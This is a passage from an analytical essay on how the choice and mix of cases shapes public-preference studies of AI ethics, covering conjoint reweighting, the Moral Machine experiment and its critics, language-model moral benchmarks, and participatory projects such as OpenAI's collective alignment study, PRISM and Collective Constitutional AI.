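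Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that a benchmark about deadly crashes may not suit a robot in a classroom or hotel. They argue that the order of the countries is more likely to carry over than the size of any preference. This is plausible, but a different mix of cases can change the order too. Suppose a feature has an effect of +0.30 in one context and −0.20 in another in country A, but +0.05 in both contexts in country B. The countries tie if the two contexts are equally common. Country A ranks higher if most cases come from the first context, and lower if most come from the second.

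Comparisons between people and machines have the same weakness. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers and asked 25 people for a yes-or-no verdict on each. It then used AMCEs to compare how five factors affected the judgments of people and language models, including whether a death was a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable. The models weighed the factors quite differently from people. Reporting each factor separately reveals more than an overall agreement rate, but psychologists wrote the stories to test particular theories, so the proportions of different cases reflect their interests. A model could match people's AMCE on one set of stories and still disagree with them in every context, just as the two countries tie in an even mix.

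### Reweighting towards a realistic mix

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) points out that most conjoint experiments make every combination of features equally likely, although some combinations are often much more common than others in reality. An experiment on candidates may show as many political novices with decades of military service as career politicians with none. The paper shows that estimates can differ substantially when researchers average over a realistic distribution of combinations instead.

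They proposed two ways to do this. Researchers who know the realistic distribution in advance can draw the cases from it. Otherwise, they can run the experiment with some other distribution and adjust the results afterwards with a statistical model. In its simplest form, the adjustment weights each verdict by its context's share of the target population of cases, divided by that context's share of the experiment.

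For the legal chatbot, suppose half the cases in the experiment involved a criminal charge and half involved a refund, but only 10% of real users face a criminal charge. Each verdict on a criminal case then gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each verdict on a refund gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is −0.15, the same figure the organizer would have obtained from a realistic mix.

Weighting reduces precision somewhat. A thousand verdicts weighted this way are about as informative as 610 collected in the right proportions. The loss is much greater when an important context was rare in the experiment. If criminal cases supplied only 20 of the thousand verdicts but should make up 40% of the total, each of those verdicts counts 20 times, and the thousand are worth about 120. If the experiment had no criminal cases, weighting cannot make up for their absence. A statistical model can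 fill the gap only by assuming that people's preferences in the missing context resemble their preferences elsewhere, and in this example they don't.

Reweighting also can't show how respondents would have judged the same cases in a different mix. It only corrects the proportions in which the verdicts are combined. If ordinary refunds looked like serious disputes because the set had few criminal cases, counting the refund verdicts more or less heavily won't undo that. Drawing cases from the realistic distribution partly avoids this problem, because respondents then form their standard from a realistic set. But it leaves few verdicts on rare situations, which may be the ones where a bad answer does the most harm.

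De la Cuesta and colleagues accept hypothetical targets as well as real-world ones. One of their two applications used a real-world distribution, and the other used a hypothetical one chosen to answer a theoretical question. An organizer might want to know what people would accept from a chatbot whose users were mostly children, even if few of its current users are. The method requires the organizer to specify the target but can't show that it is the right one.

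### When the average and the majority disagree

Even with a perfectly realistic mix of cases, an AMCE doesn't measure how many people favour a feature. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed that an AMCE can be positive for a feature that most people dislike, because it combines how many people favour the feature with how often it decides their choices.

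In a hypothetical study, 100 people choose between pairs of chatbot replies. The replies vary in whether they contain a safety warning and whether they cite sources, and all four combinations are equally common. Forty people care most about warnings and choose a reply with one over a reply without. The other sixty care most about sources. They dislike warnings, but consider them only when both replies cite sources or neither does.

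For the forty, adding a warning raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 25% to 75%, an effect of +0.50. For the sixty, it lowers the chance from 62.5% to 37.5%, an effect of −0.25. The effect is smaller for the sixty because half of their choices depend on sources alone. The AMCE is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.05, but an organizer who reported from this that people prefer warnings would be wrong about the sixty.

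Defenders of the AMCE answered in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023). They accept that the AMCE mixes the direction of preferences with their intensity, but argue that a measure for elections should do so. Real candidates almost never differ in only one respect, so a voter's mild dislike of a feature often doesn't change their vote. A campaign wants to know how a feature would change a candidate's expected share of the vote, which the AMCE estimates. In the example, adding a warning does raise a reply's average share of the choices by five points.

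Bansak and colleagues compare the AMCE to the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it. Intensity here means how many of the available rivals a feature helps an option beat, not how strongly people feel. It therefore depends on which rivals the organizer includes in the set of cases.

Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes two uses of conjoint experiments that researchers often confuse: estimating how a feature affects an option's chance of being chosen, and describing what people prefer. Ganter argues that the AMCE suits only the first, and proposes another measure, the average component preference, for the second.

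The defence from elections is convincing when the organizer's cases resemble the contests the result is meant to predict, but it is weaker when the organizer is writing a rule. Suppose the developers have already decided that every reply will cite sources and want to know whether to add warnings as well. If the organizer repeats the experiment with sources in every reply, the sixty people who put sources first will judge on warnings alone, and they oppose warnings. The AMCE falls from +0.05 to −0.10, although nobody's preferences have changed.

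## What did the Moral Machine's dilemmas settle before anyone answered?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill after its brakes fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, far more than any of the trolley experiments had collected.

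In each case, visitors saw two pictures, one showing who would die if the car stayed on course and the other who would die if it swerved. They clicked on the outcome they preferred. The 13 cases in a session varied nine features: species (humans or pets), the number of victims, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save a group.

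### How a program built the crashes

A program generated the Moral Machine's cases from a cast of 20 characters chosen by Awad and colleagues, including a baby in a pushchair, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. It placed up to five characters on each side of a dilemma. For a case about sex, it drew matched pairs, such as a female and a male athlete, and put the women on one side and the men on the other. For a case about numbers, it put the same characters on both sides, then added at least one more to one side. It then chose at random which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and what the crossing signals showed. These rules could produce about 26 million different cases.

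The researchers also varied the order of the cases between sessions, swapped the left and right pictures at random, and played a short animation after each choice to help people clear their minds. These are sensible precautions against order effects, but they don't affect which questions the cases raise.

The researchers also settled the mix of cases. Each session had two cases for each of six features (species, numbers, age, sex, fitness and status) and one case assembled completely at random. Before the program added lanes and signals, its rules allowed 1,421,927 line-ups of characters. About 82% of these were about numbers, and only 461, or about one in 3,000, were about age. If sessions had been drawn at random, with every possible line-up equally likely, they would hardly ever have included a case about age. Equal shares let the researchers measure all six effects well, but they don't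 match the proportions in any real set of crashes.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the main results as average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Each is the gap between visitors' chances of sparing one kind of character and its opposite. The largest effects favoured humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). Visitors also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally (0.35), people of higher status (0.35), the fit (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and, slightly, staying on course (0.06). A gap of 0.49 means that visitors choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger about 75% of the time, while a gap of 0.12 means that they spared women over men about 56% of the time.

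These preferences varied in strength between countries. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. But when Awad and colleagues divided the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves into two groups by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion, the two groups never had opposite preferences.

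### What visitors could not reject

Somebody had to die in every case people judged. The website also let visitors design their own crashes, where they could mark a character as injured or the outcome as unknown. Awad and colleagues left both possibilities out of the judged cases "for simplicity". The main experiment therefore didn't ask about uncertain harm, which critics such as Goodall consider the real problem in driving, even though Awad and colleagues had built a way to ask about it.

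The dilemmas also gave the car exact information about who everybody was. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects that nobody can tell a person's social worth by looking, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some murderers wear expensive suits. There is no reason to expect a car's cameras to do better.

In each dilemma, the car had two possible courses, and visitors could only choose between them. They couldn't answer that the car should ignore who the people were or choose at random, or that someone other than a website visitor should decide.

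The list of features also suggested to visitors which ones might matter. To build the status cases, the team sorted characters into three levels of "social value", with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. Every status case set people from a lower level against people from a higher one. A visitor could save the homeless person every time, but couldn't object to the ranking. Awad and colleagues say in a footnote that the levels reflect widespread perceptions, and that the team doesn't endorse valuing some people above others. For the published result, they compared only homeless people with executives.

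Jaques argues that such a disclaimer doesn't make the cases neutral. People who have to choose will look for any difference between the two sides, and if one person is homeless, the case encourages them to treat homelessness as a reason. The argument is somewhat overstated, because visitors could always decide by the car's lane instead, and sometimes by the crossing signals. But it explains how people might express a preference that they would reject as a rule.

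Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine's list of characteristics had included race. Visitors forced to choose between black and white pedestrians might well have favoured one group on average, but that would not mean the public wants racist cars. Visitors answered questions about fitness but not race because the researchers had put fitness on the list and left race off.

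### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray tested whether the two-answer format had produced the preferences for saving some kinds of people over others. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question for each of eight features. About half had to choose which group the car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives" of both groups equally.

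The forced choices followed the same pattern as the Moral Machine's results. But when people could choose equal treatment, it was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray added killing to the third answer, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

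| Groups | Forced choice | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

With the second wording, 88.8% wanted cars to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status, but 53.1% preferred to save people who were obeying the law.

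In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This result is weak evidence about any single feature, because respondents who wanted cars to favour children had to accept discrimination by sex and status as well.

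### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), accepted that the way researchers measure these preferences can affect the results, but also found a fault in the new format. In the first study, two of the three answers were worded in terms of the car killing somebody, whereas the third was worded only in terms of treating lives equally. That wording is favourable, and it would be equally accurate to write that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The less favourable wording in the second study had already reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

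This is a good objection to the exact percentages in the first study, but majorities still favored ignoring sex, fitness and status under the second wording. The change in wording may not explain the whole drop, since the first study used samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations and the second used American online workers.

Awad and colleagues also argue that their format gave visitors some way to treat people equally. Those who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done so, the experiment would have found no preference about age.

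The published effects limit how many visitors can have ignored a feature. Suppose a share *e* of visitors ignored it and so favoured each side equally often. Even if everyone else always favoured the same side, the gap between the sides could not exceed 1 − *e*. The gap for sex was 0.12, so up to 88% of visitors could have ignored sex, which is close to the 92.6% who chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study. The two results therefore barely conflict, and the weak average preference for women may come from a small minority.

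At most 51% of visitors can have ignored age, compared with 61.1% who wanted cars to ignore it in the second study and 77.3% in the first. At most 65% can have ignored status, compared with 84.7% who wanted cars to ignore it. The different samples may explain part of these gaps. But some people probably want cars to ignore age or status as a rule and still take it into account when they see a picture of a child, or of an executive next to a homeless person.

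The reply also included unpublished data from a third method. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could put it in the middle to give both equal weight. The middle had no label, so visitors did not see the attractive phrase "treat equally" there. 585,531 users moved at least one slider.

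Users most often set the slider to the middle for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, but not for species, numbers, age or obeying the law. Awad and colleagues saw a broad match with the original results on all eight of these features. The exception was status, where users had favoured people of higher status in the cases but wanted equal treatment when they set the slider. The researchers suggest that the cases revealed an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

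Each slider had a neutral midpoint but started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the 13 choices they had just made. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that people may not want to contradict their earlier decisions. If so, the sliders understate support for equal treatment, while Bigman and Gray's first wording probably overstates it. Both methods still suggest that people want cars to ignore status.

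### Equal treatment or impartiality?

When asked about group size, 39.7% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted the car to treat a larger and a smaller group equally. It isn't clear what they meant. If the car tossed a coin, it would kill the larger group half the time, yet only 0.3% of the sample said they wanted it to save fewer people. Respondents may have had something other than a coin toss in mind, or may have just liked the sound of equality.

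Bigman later worked with two critics on a clearer version of the third answer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that impartiality is a better concept than equality. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define an impartial choice as one that certain considerations don't influence. An impartial car ignores whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman, but it still needs a rule for deciding which way to steer, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between staying and swerving.

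These rules can have very different results. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is in the next lane, a car that always stays on course kills the woman. This is impartial because her sex played no part, but she did not have an equal chance of survival. If a mother and child are both in the car's path, and swerving could save either one but not both, staying on course would kill both. An organizer might therefore combine rules and have the car choose at random which one to save.

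The researchers gave 102 people nine cases each, three about sex, three about status and three about age. The third answer was a different decision rule in each of the three.

| | Chose the impartial answer |
|---|---:|
| Decision rule: stay on course | 76% |
| Decision rule: choose at random | 67% |
| Decision rule: alternate | 61% |
| Case: man or woman | 90% |
| Case: doctor or homeless person | 74% |
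| Case: child or elderly person | 41% |

The sample was small, and someone who chose to let the car stay on course may have cared more about not swerving than about impartiality. But the wording of the alternating answer made it clear that the car would sometimes kill each person, so it didn't have the advantage of the phrase "treat equally". With this more concrete format, people still wanted cars to ignore sex and usually status, but most wanted cars to save the child. So the Moral Machine's result on age may be closer to what people want than Bigman and Gray's first study suggested.

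An organizer who adds a third option to a forced choice also has to decide how to word it. "Treat equally", "ignore personal features" and "choose at random" are all reasonable names for it, and support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 61% to 41% as researchers changed the wording, the samples and the question.

### One driver or every car

A third answer wouldn't satisfy Jaques, who thinks the cases present the wrong kind of decision. Each shows a single crash, but Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves away from a baby and hits an elderly man makes one terrible choice. If every car follows a rule to do this, elderly people may no longer be able to go out safely. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where children run about unharmed while the cars veer towards the old.

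Other rules also look worse as policies. If cars always swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians will be safer walking in the road. If cars spare only those who cross legally, jaywalking becomes punishable by death. Thinking about a policy also brings up choices that the pictures leave out, such as where to put crossings and guard rails and how to give drivers and pedestrians a clear view.

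The car park example is exaggerated, since cars there move slowly and the rule would apply only when a car couldn't avoid hitting someone. The general objection is stronger, because elderly people could reasonably object to a rule that ranks their lives below other people's, even if it seldom applied.

Bigman and Gray's experiment partly tests this objection, because they asked how cars should be programmed, whereas the Moral Machine asked what the car should do. Even so, 96.1% of those who faced a forced choice would program cars to save children at the expense of the elderly. Most people rejected the ranking only when they were asked about a policy and also offered a way to avoid ranking.

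The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He points out that English courts convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves, and he thinks it naive to decide in advance, by collecting preferences, which innocent people a car may kill. He also objects that public morality develops slowly through history, literature and experience, whereas the Moral Machine gathers uninformed preferences from people who respond instantly, as if playing a computer game.

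Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that laws change, and that in a democracy public preferences may properly influence how they change. The sailors were also acting in an emergency, while lawmakers have time to consider rules for cars. This answers the claim that such preferences are irrelevant to law, but not Harris's complaint about hasty verdicts. That complaint applies to the website's format and would carry less weight if people had information and time to discuss the cases.

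Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of public preferences, but did not propose to put the majority's verdicts straight into cars. Their example was a German ethics commission that in 2017 proposed to prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. They said that a government with such a rule would have to explain it and should expect a backlash when a car killed a child, but they didn't say that the commission was wrong. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the team, later wrote that it was reasonable to trust the specialists but unfortunate that citizens had had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

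This purpose makes some of the criticism less serious, but it also requires predicting accurately what would anger the public, and answers to forced choices may be a poor guide to that. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman cite experiments in which De Freitas and Cikara found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even when they did not favour that group. A government that learned from the Moral Machine that people prefer to save the young might not expect them to object to a car that does so deliberately.

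### From verdicts to a voting system

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers also worked on a system for making such decisions automatically. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the website's comparisons, made by 1,303,778 people. They proposed to learn a model of each person's preferences, combine these into one model of society's preferences, and have a self-driving car consult it in a crash, but only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

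The model gives each outcome *x* a utility that varies randomly around an average, μₓ, which depends on features such as the number, age and sex of the victims. The predicted share of people who prefer *x* to *y* is Φ(μₓ − μᵧ), where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for this kind of model, the outcome with the highest average utility is an acceptable winner under many common voting rules.

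Choosing the option with the higher average utility makes the car's decision easy to compute, but it can turn a weak preference into an absolute rule. If saving the women has an average utility 0.15 higher than saving the men, the model predicts that 56% of people prefer it, the same share as in the Moral Machine's choices. In a crash where nothing else differs, the system would save the women every time. A person who thinks sex is irrelevant can affect the combined model only through a near-zero weight for sex. The system has no option to ignore sex because the website never offered one.

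### What a language model's score can mean

Researchers now use the 2018 results as a standard for language models. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave written crash dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Takemoto calculated an AMCE for each of the nine features and measured the distance between a model's results and those of the original human participants:

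D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's effect for feature *i* and hᵢ is the human effect. Larger models tended to be closer to the human results, with a tenfold increase in size reducing the distance by about 21%. Takemoto describes this as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment", but also says the distance measures agreement with the average preferences of the participants, who were mostly from Western countries, and not with a universal moral standard.

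The choice of features and their equal weighting have odd consequences for this score. Suppose one model matches the human results on five features but ignores age, sex, fitness and status, as the German commission proposed. Using the nine published effects, its distance is √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or 0.63. A second model ignores only how many people die and matches the human results on everything else. Its distance is 0.51, so it counts as closer to human judgment than the first model.

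A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a distance of about 1.07. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models and reports distances of 0.85 for GPT-4o, 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2, which is worse than chance. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person, it began to favour people of lower status, and its distance from progressive human participants was 1.16. The paper rightly notes that one line of instruction could change the model's choices this much. But part of the increase in distance came from dropping a preference for the rich over the homeless that the website's own users rejected on the sliders.

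The models also face a forced choice. Takemoto analysed only responses that clearly chose one of the two outcomes. If a model answered that the car shouldn't consider who the victims were, that answer would lower its rate of valid responses but not affect its moral score.

So the score can show whether a model makes roughly the same trade-offs as the website's visitors when it has to choose, and whether a new version or a different prompt has changed those trade-offs. A decrease in the distance between the model's choices and the visitors' average is evidence of better moral judgment only if that average is worth copying on each feature, and there is good reason to think it isn't worth copying on status.

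Ng and Kasneci use the country results more cautiously. They describe their benchmark as a record of how preferences vary, and recommend using it alongside protections for individual rights. But they kept the two-way choice in their robot cases. In one, a robot can give a single rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient, both of whom risk losing mobility without it. They count it as a failure of pluralism if a model behaves the same way regardless of country, so a robot that gave the two patients an equal chance everywhere would fail.

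## How have AI projects chosen the cases they put to the public?

The Moral Machine's team wrote the rules that produced every crash scenario, and visitors could only judge the results. Later projects have mostly asked the public about chatbots. Some organizers wrote every case themselves, while others took questions from online forums or let participants bring their own.

### OpenAI's study of its own rules

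OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out its rules for how its models should behave. In 2025 it compared these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The researchers selected requests that a user might send to a chatbot, and participants judged possible answers to them without reading the Spec (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

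Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the data and described the cases in more detail. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria for a good or bad answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, but no other participant saw or rated these.

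All the requests were synthetic, generated from realistic scenarios about 12 sections of the Spec that the researchers thought involved subjective values. The sections covered topics such as fairness, empathy, admitting uncertainty, refusing requests neutrally, erotica and gore, and targeted political manipulation. One request is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and another is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In a third, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The team removed low-quality requests, leaving 986 in the released dataset.

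Language models wrote the answers too. According to OpenAI's first report, three of the four answers represented different realistic opinions about how to reply, and GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model at the time, wrote the fourth, so participants could always compare the others with a standard chatbot reply. Hitzig and colleagues instead say that a model wrote answers from various points of view and the team picked four at random, in which case participants may not have had a standard reply for comparison.

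OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect preferences the model had already learned. In the same study, Hitzig and colleagues scored the original answers by the criteria that participants had rated, and the scores matched the crowd's order for 61% of pairs. This makes an effect of training more plausible, because it would be surprising if a company's rules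 predicted people's rankings much better than their own criteria did. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two figures use different measures and the scoring method was simple. OpenAI could find out how much the rules contribute by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec.

### What a set drawn from the Spec can test

Cases drawn from the Spec are a good way to find out whether people dislike what it recommends in the areas it covers, and they can also reveal unclear wording. OpenAI sorted the study's proposals into clarifications of what the Spec was already meant to say and changes to its principles. The researchers deliberately chose disputable sections, so rules that nobody would oppose didn't inflate the agreement rate.

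But the researchers decided what was disputable. The 12 sections don't include the Spec's instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority. These cases were therefore unlikely to reveal any public objection to rules that OpenAI considers settled. A request could still touch on rules outside the 12 sections. Hitzig and colleagues, for example, relate the manager's request to a section on hateful content.

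The study also couldn't easily find subjects that the Spec had missed. Suppose a participant thought that chatbots shouldn't encourage lonely people to depend on them. She could write this as a criterion if one of the requests she was given raised the issue, but she couldn't submit a request from a lonely user herself.

The cases also gave participants little reason to think about other users. OpenAI notes that participants judged answers in isolation, for instance by ranking replies to a request for erotica without considering children's safety. Its internal reviewers did consider wider risks, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass political manipulation. The public and the Spec therefore differed mostly in areas where it is hard to judge a rule's effects from a single request. The Moral Machine had the same problem, because it showed people a single crash when the choice was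 about a rule for every car.

Some requests were easier to judge because they revealed the user's purpose, which a chatbot often has to guess. The manager states his prejudice, but he could have asked only which interview questions are legal, as an honest employer might.

OpenAI says one limitation of the study is that the prompts it selected "shaped the feedback". Hitzig and colleagues add that using synthetic, value-laden requests affects which trade-offs are visible. The 80% figure also depends on this mix of requests.

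A follow-up study tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences among new answers. The team recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones, who ranked three answers to each request. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the criteria apply to other people and other answers. But the team reused 140 of the original requests, so the study couldn't show whether the criteria would apply to other requests.

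The team also had to decide which of the participants' views to keep. It released one version of the data with all the usable criteria and a condensed version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. On average, participants who considered the request about polygyny wanted the chatbot to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also to include relevant Islamic context. The condensed version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

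OpenAI adopted some of the changes from the study, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Starting from questions people have asked

Organizers can avoid relying on their own rules by collecting questions from elsewhere, as Feng and colleagues did when they took legal cases from Reddit. They edited some cases for clarity or to protect the writer's identity. GPT-4 then varied, one at a time, the facts that legal experts had named in the workshops. The researchers could set how many variations it wrote and how finely they differed.

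This method can produce many cases but few new subjects. If none of the original 33 involved an eviction, varying the age of the game company's players wouldn't produce one. The legal experts also had a lot of influence because they decided which facts would vary. A tenant might care whether a chatbot's advice would anger a landlord, even if no lawyer had thought to mention it.

The plan did give the public some power to correct this. Besides rating the answers, crowd workers could edit a case or choose a different fact to vary, and other workers would then judge the new version. OpenAI's participants could not change cases in this way. But Feng and colleagues expected ambiguous cases, and cases on which people had no firm opinion, to make poor precedents. Removing both kinds would make the cases in the repository more clear-cut than the questions people really ask. In 2023 the team was still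 looking for a way to tell when it had collected enough judgements.

Others have since proposed ways to use and maintain a repository. Caputo describes the next step as letting models extrapolate from its cases when they answer new requests. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an AI Court that would curate a public repository of precedents and add new cases when they exposed gaps in the old ones. If people could bring complaints to such a court, they would have some control over which questions it considered. The court would still need a rule for deciding which complaints to hear.

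Some of the same researchers later built a tool that lets experts write rules for a chatbot while testing them on cases. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) tried it with 22 experts in mental health and law. The experts started with realistic cases sampled from earlier datasets, but they could also take a conversation in a new direction or write a case from scratch. So an expert who thought a rule would fail in some situation could show the others without waiting for the organizers to add a case.

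Before building the tool, the team had observed 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules. The experts' discussions became richer once they had example conversations. One expert described what could prompt a rule: "I keep seeing this thing over and over and it's incorrect". Looking for repeated mistakes is a sensible way to find common faults, provided that the mistakes are also common outside the workshop. If an organizer fills the set of examples with conversations about suicide, experts will notice repeated mistakes about suicide and may write several rules to prevent them, but none for a mistake about eating disorders that appears only once.

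### Letting participants choose the topic

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, let its participants choose what to discuss instead of giving them a fixed list of cases. The 1,500 participants held live conversations with language models and rated the answers. Each participant could have up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something that people in their community or country would disagree about.

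Participants brought up abortion, religion, elections, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but also travel, cooking and personal relationships. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, and older participants asked for travel recommendations more often than the youngest. So when participants write the cases, recruiting different people also changes the mix of cases. The instructions affect the mix too, since asking for something controversial will produce more conversations about abortion than people would otherwise start.

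This freedom makes disagreements harder to study, because PRISM has only one person's judgements for each opening message. If one participant prefers a blunt answer about immigration and another prefers a gentle answer about divorce, the difference may come from their values or just from the topics they chose.

Participants also had no control over the answers they received. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM's opening answers were too alike, even though 21 models wrote them. In their example, a user tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the models offer only secular replies, the dataset can't show that anyone would have preferred one that affirmed their faith.

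The team, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how common the problem is. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each request, they prepared three answers that differed along one dimension of values and added a standard answer from Meta's Llama model. Most sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or an emphasis on economic and physical security with one on self-expression.

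People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave the same requests to 21 current models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. So an organizer can't get a varied set of answers just by using many models. The 41% figure depends on the two dimensions the researchers chose to measure, so it isn't a general estimate of how many people chatbots fail to represent.

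When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%. They also trained models on PRISM's opening messages, using another model to choose the answer that best fitted a given value. The trained models barely learned the value from PRISM's original answers but learned it well from the more varied ones. Because a model chose the answers, the experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but not whether people liked the results.

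Zhang and colleagues then collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, which combines the two ways of choosing a topic. Its 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries judged some opening requests written by the team and some they wrote themselves. The annotators wrote all the later messages in each conversation. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can compare opinions on the same case. The annotators' own requests cover more of what people use chatbots for.

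For each opening request, annotators chose from four answers, one a standard Llama answer and three written to differ from one another. This gave them a wider choice than PRISM did, but the options still depended on the organizer's idea of which differences matter. Someone who wants a short reply, or a question back, may have little preference among four long answers that express different values.

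### Voting on rules instead of cases

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public about rules, so they did not have to choose cases. In their project, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements of how a chatbot should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the statements with wide support.

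A participant who worried about lonely users could propose a rule about them without waiting for a suitable case or accepting anybody's stipulations. The organizers still provided some example statements and removed contributions they considered irrelevant, hateful or duplicated. So they had some influence on the agenda, but much less than OpenAI had over its requests.

The disadvantage is that people can agree on a rule without noticing that it conflicts with another. Most would probably support both "be respectful to users" and "oppose discrimination", but the manager who doesn't want to hire women brings the two into conflict. On average, CoVal participants who considered his request wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection but keep a neutral tone instead of scolding him. A reply can't fully do both, and a vote on general statements might never have revealed the problem.

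These ratings show that cases don't automatically resolve such conflicts either. But participants also had to rank replies to the manager, and a reply has to strike some balance between objecting and staying neutral. An organizer can learn more about which issues people care about from their statements, but needs at least some cases to learn how they would settle a conflict.

### Keeping the requests that divide people

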